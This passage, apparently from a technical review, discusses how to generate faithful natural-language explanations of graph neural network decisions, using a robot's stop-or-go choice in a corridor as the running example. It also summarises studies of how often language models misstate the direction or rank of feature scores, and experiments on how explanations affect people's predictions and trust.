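| "The network gave most weight to X" | Attention weights | True | False | False |
| "Without X, it would have driven on" | Removing X changes the decision | False | True | False |
| "X alone would have made it stop" | The network stops with only X in the graph, and drives on with nobody | False | True | False |
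| "X counted against stopping" | A signed score and the type of removal | True by deletion, false by zeroing | False | True by both |
| "It stopped because of X" | Removing X changes the decision, and X alone reproduces it | False | True | False |

Zeroing messages instead of deleting nodes changes only one verdict, the one on whether A counted against stopping.

*Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents a tool with a similar distinction. An explanation is counterfactual if removing it changes the prediction, and factual if keeping it preserves the prediction. The tool checks the explanations it generates in a separate step.

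Checking the claim that B alone would have made the robot stop requires a run with an empty graph, because some policies stop by default. Such a policy would stop even if the only entity in the graph were harmless. The stop-or-go network drives on when its graph is empty, so B causes the stop when it is the only entity in the graph.

"Because" needs both kinds of test. Let d be the network's decision, G the full graph and S the group of entities that the sentence names. "It stopped because of S" should then require

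d(G) = stop, d(G∖S) = drive on, d(S) = stop

and no smaller group within S should pass the same tests. This is stricter than everyday speech, where people say "because of A" even if A was only one of several things needed. The stricter rule makes sense for a robot's log, because an engineer who reads that the robot stopped because of A may expect A to be enough next time.

If a graph with only one person is too unusual for the sufficiency test to be reliable, the engineer can use the weaker sentence "without B, the network would have chosen to drive on". The sentence mentions the network because deleting B from the graph doesn't show what would have happened in the corridor.

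### How many entities to name

Systems that put scores into words usually fix the number of items in advance, regardless of the decision being explained. Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, used a language model to describe GNNExplainer's output and limited each explanation to seven features and seven nodes, citing a 1956 theory about how many items people can hold in mind. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, used four features to keep the text short. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used three.

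A fixed limit can produce a list that contains no reason for the decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues ranked features by the absolute size of their Shapley values. In one of their datasets, the top three features all pushed towards passing for 33% of the students whom a model would send to remedial classes. The model selected students whose predicted chance of failing exceeded 10%, so a student could be selected even if most of the evidence was favourable. Similarly, in the stop-or-go example, A ranks first by the absolute change in score after deletion, although A counted against stopping.

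A better explanation names the smallest group of entities that passes both removal tests, then mentions any strong opposing entities separately. In the stop-or-go example, it would read "The robot stopped because of pedestrian B. Pedestrian A and the cart made stopping less likely."

When an explanation names a group of entities, the wording should show how they combine to affect the decision. If either of two pedestrians alone would have stopped the robot, the sentence should be "either pedestrian was enough". If they block the corridor only together, it should be "it stopped because of the two pedestrians together".

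Sometimes too many groups pass both tests, as with the robot that waits because five people are approaching and only three are leaving. Deleting any one person doesn't change the decision. Deleting any two of the five makes the robot move, and any two of them alone make it wait, so ten different pairs pass. Naming one pair would be arbitrary, and the accurate explanation is "no single person made the difference, because more people were approaching than leaving". The second half of that explanation needs its own test, such as turning one or two people around in a simulator. If the robot still stops when the graph is empty, the explanation should state that none of the detected entities was needed.

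When two entities nearly tie, readers may still take the order of their names as a ranking, as the checking software from He and Martens usually does. An engineer can test for near ties by shifting everyone's position by the detector's usual error and recomputing the scores. If two entities often swap places, the sentence should describe them as about equally important. It helps to check the signs first, because two entities with effects of almost the same size, such as A and B, may have pushed in opposite directions.

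### Naming the removal and the uncertainty

An explanation for a bystander can be a single sentence, but the engineer's log should also record the tests behind it. For the stop-or-go example, the log could read: "Stop, probability 0.565. Deleting B changes the decision, and B alone reproduces it. Deleting A or the cart makes stopping more likely." If the log didn't specify deletion, a second engineer might zero A's message instead, get the opposite result, and conclude that the log was wrong.

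The log should also record how much the ranking varies across runs. *NEURON* (2026), which presents a system that explains clinical predictions, resampled the feature scores 30 times and checked whether the text still mentioned the same clinical factors. It reported 95% confidence intervals, and the factors hardly changed. A robot's log could similarly record that B ranked first in 24 of 30 runs of GNNExplainer. This would not mean an 80% chance that B was the reason, because an explainer can make the same mistake every time. For deletion, which involves no random numbers, the log could instead record how often the result holds when the entities' positions shift slightly.

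### What a language model adds

The simplest way to put a ranking into words is to have software fill in a template with the names of nodes and a feature, as Lin and colleagues did for block stacking. The wording can still overstate what the ranking shows, but it does so in the same way every time, so an engineer can check it once. A language model writes more natural text, but the meaning may change each time.

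*GraphNarrator* (2024) fine-tunes a language model on high-quality explanations because an outside language model has no information about how the GNN reached its decision. Cedro and Martens instead gave GPT-4o the scores, the features and the prediction in a prompt. One of the resulting texts explains why a GNN predicted a high salary for a basketball player. GNNExplainer had scored the number of games played at 0.561, and the text adds that playing more games "often signals competence and reliability". The score doesn't measure reliability, and because it is unsigned, it doesn't show whether the number of games raised or lowered the prediction. The text also never mentions the playing position that received the highest score, 0.615.

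Cedro and Martens consider such narratives more valuable than plain descriptions, which only list features and neighbours, because people find stories easier to follow and remember. A plain description seems safer for a robot's log, but it can still contain the error. Their own example of one includes the claim that the number of games pushed the prediction "towards" a high salary.

When explaining a robot's decision, it is most tempting to add a motive. A language model given the scores for the corridor might write that the robot stopped "to be polite". None of the scores measures politeness, and removing pedestrian B can't test for it. If the training reward penalised coming close to people, the engineer can report that as a fact about training, separately from the explanation of this stop.

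Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to explain the behaviour of simulated search-and-rescue agents. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. In some situations, both kinds would make the same move. When the agent in such a situation was exploring, GPT-4 identified its strategy in none of 20 cases if it received only a task description, and in none if it received examples of the agent's past behaviour. It tended to say that the agent was trying to rescue people. When it received rules from a decision tree that imitated the agent, it was right in 90% of cases.

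Language models can also get the direction of scores wrong. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared a fluent explanation of a borrower's credit risk with the scores in the prompt. According to the explanation, the borrower's age, income and plan to fund a business venture raised the risk, but all three had lowered it. The explanation also left out the loan amount, which had raised the risk. Three of the four claims that could be checked were backwards, although this was only one text.

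Van den Bulck and colleagues provide much broader evidence. They used five language models to explain 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. A separate model extracted the claims from each explanation so that software could compare them with the scores. The table shows how often the explanations gave the right direction and rank for the top features.

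| Language model | Direction correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a "plausible falsehood". The two smallest models made this error with more than half of the favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When all three top features favoured passing, two models invented problems, for example telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

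These data were tables, not graphs, but a language model could make the same mistake with cart C. A parked cart is a sensible reason to stop, so a model that receives the three entities and the decision could easily list the cart as a reason, even though it counted against stopping.

Extra information in the prompt can also cause errors. In some texts, GPT-4o mini listed poor health as a factor in a student's result, although the prompt stated that the prediction model hadn't used health. Similarly, if the prompt includes a camera label showing that a pedestrian was looking at a phone, a robot's language model might mention the phone even though the policy never received that label. Leaving out such information would prevent this error, but not errors about the remaining features. On one dataset, GPT-4o mini invented more feature values when the prompt left out protected attributes such as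 age and gender.

Software can catch some of these errors before anyone reads the text. He and Martens had a language model extract the rank, direction and value of each feature from a text, used a fixed rule to compare them with the scores, and sent any mismatches back for a rewrite. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 out of 100 to 3. Part of this improvement may be because Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes better than the model that produced the original texts. A version with more detailed instructions for each correction left nine texts with errors.

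This check doesn't cover motives or other added assumptions. He and Martens tried to judge these by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, but found the results uninformative. A predictable sentence, such as "the robot stopped to be polite", may well be false. The check also depends on the scores being faithful. If the score table contains only attention weights, a text that accurately reports that pedestrian A has the highest score passes, even if A had little effect on the decision.

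*From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) uses a language model to explain a GNN, and measures how much the GNN's accuracy falls without the nodes in the explanation. This tests whether the explanation includes the right nodes, but not whether its sentences about them are true. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models* (Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues, 2024) starts from a counterfactual that another explainer has found, so the language model only has to describe a change that is known to alter the prediction. The result is close to "without B, it would have driven on". This seems the best use of a language model for robots, provided that software also checks the finished sentence against the change.

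### Experiments with people

Zhang and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's next action. The 29 participants, all from a university, watched a simulated agent and predicted its next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from GPT-4 with the decision rules, GPT-4 with examples of past behaviour, a plain text version of the rules, or a human expert. They referred to things such as rooms and rubble, but the study used a decision tree that imitated the agent, not a graph network.

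With GPT-4's rule-based explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with explanations from past behaviour, and 18 times as high as with the plain rules. The odds did not differ significantly from those with the expert's explanations. If these ratios are comparable, people predicted worse with the explanations from past behaviour or the plain rules than with no explanation at all. The result for the plain rules is a reason to be cautious about templates, because a text can follow the rules exactly and still be hard to use.

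Participants didn't clearly prefer the explanations that helped them. In 81 comparisons, they rated GPT-4's rule-based explanations and those based on past behaviour about equally. In interviews, some said that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but that they still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

Zhang and colleagues' data don't firmly establish their conclusion that people can't reliably detect false statements in explanations. The odds that a participant reported an error were 1.6 times as high when the explanation contained one, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.3 to 10. The study may have been too small to detect a real ability to spot errors.

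*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) asked people to rate explanations for unexpected actions by household robots in six written scenarios. Explanations that gave the key circumstances and a following action averaged 4.06 for usefulness, compared with 1.53 for those that gave only a specific action. This supports naming the things around a robot that affected its decision. Belief-desire-intention robots store explicit goals, so an engineer can check a stated motive against the program, but a GNN policy usually has no such record.

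The closest evidence on trust comes from Cedro and Martens, who surveyed 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. For each of two tasks, the respondents rated GNNExplainer's output, the narrative, and both together on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Scores and graph | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Increased trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

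The narrative alone was significantly more convincing than GNNExplainer's output, but its effect on trust was not statistically significant. Adding the narrative to GNNExplainer's output raised trust significantly. The survey didn't measure whether the narratives were true, and the basketball text contains reasons that no score supports, so at least some of the extra trust may be undeserved. But no participant saw a deliberately false narrative, so the survey can't show how much one would raise trust.

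*GnnXemplar* (2025) also measured preference, asking people to choose between text rules and pictures of subgraphs in five comparisons. It removed details about features from the text because pictures can't show them. This makes the comparison fairer, but a more detailed text might contain more errors.

A better experiment for robots would use a scene like the stop-or-go example. Half of the participants would read "it stopped because of pedestrian A" and the other half "it stopped because of pedestrian B". Everyone would rate their trust in the robot and then predict what it would do if the named pedestrian were absent. Participants who believed the explanation they read should predict that the robot would drive on, which would be correct for B but not for A. Comparing the two groups could therefore show whether the false explanation earned as much trust as the true one and how far it misled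 people.
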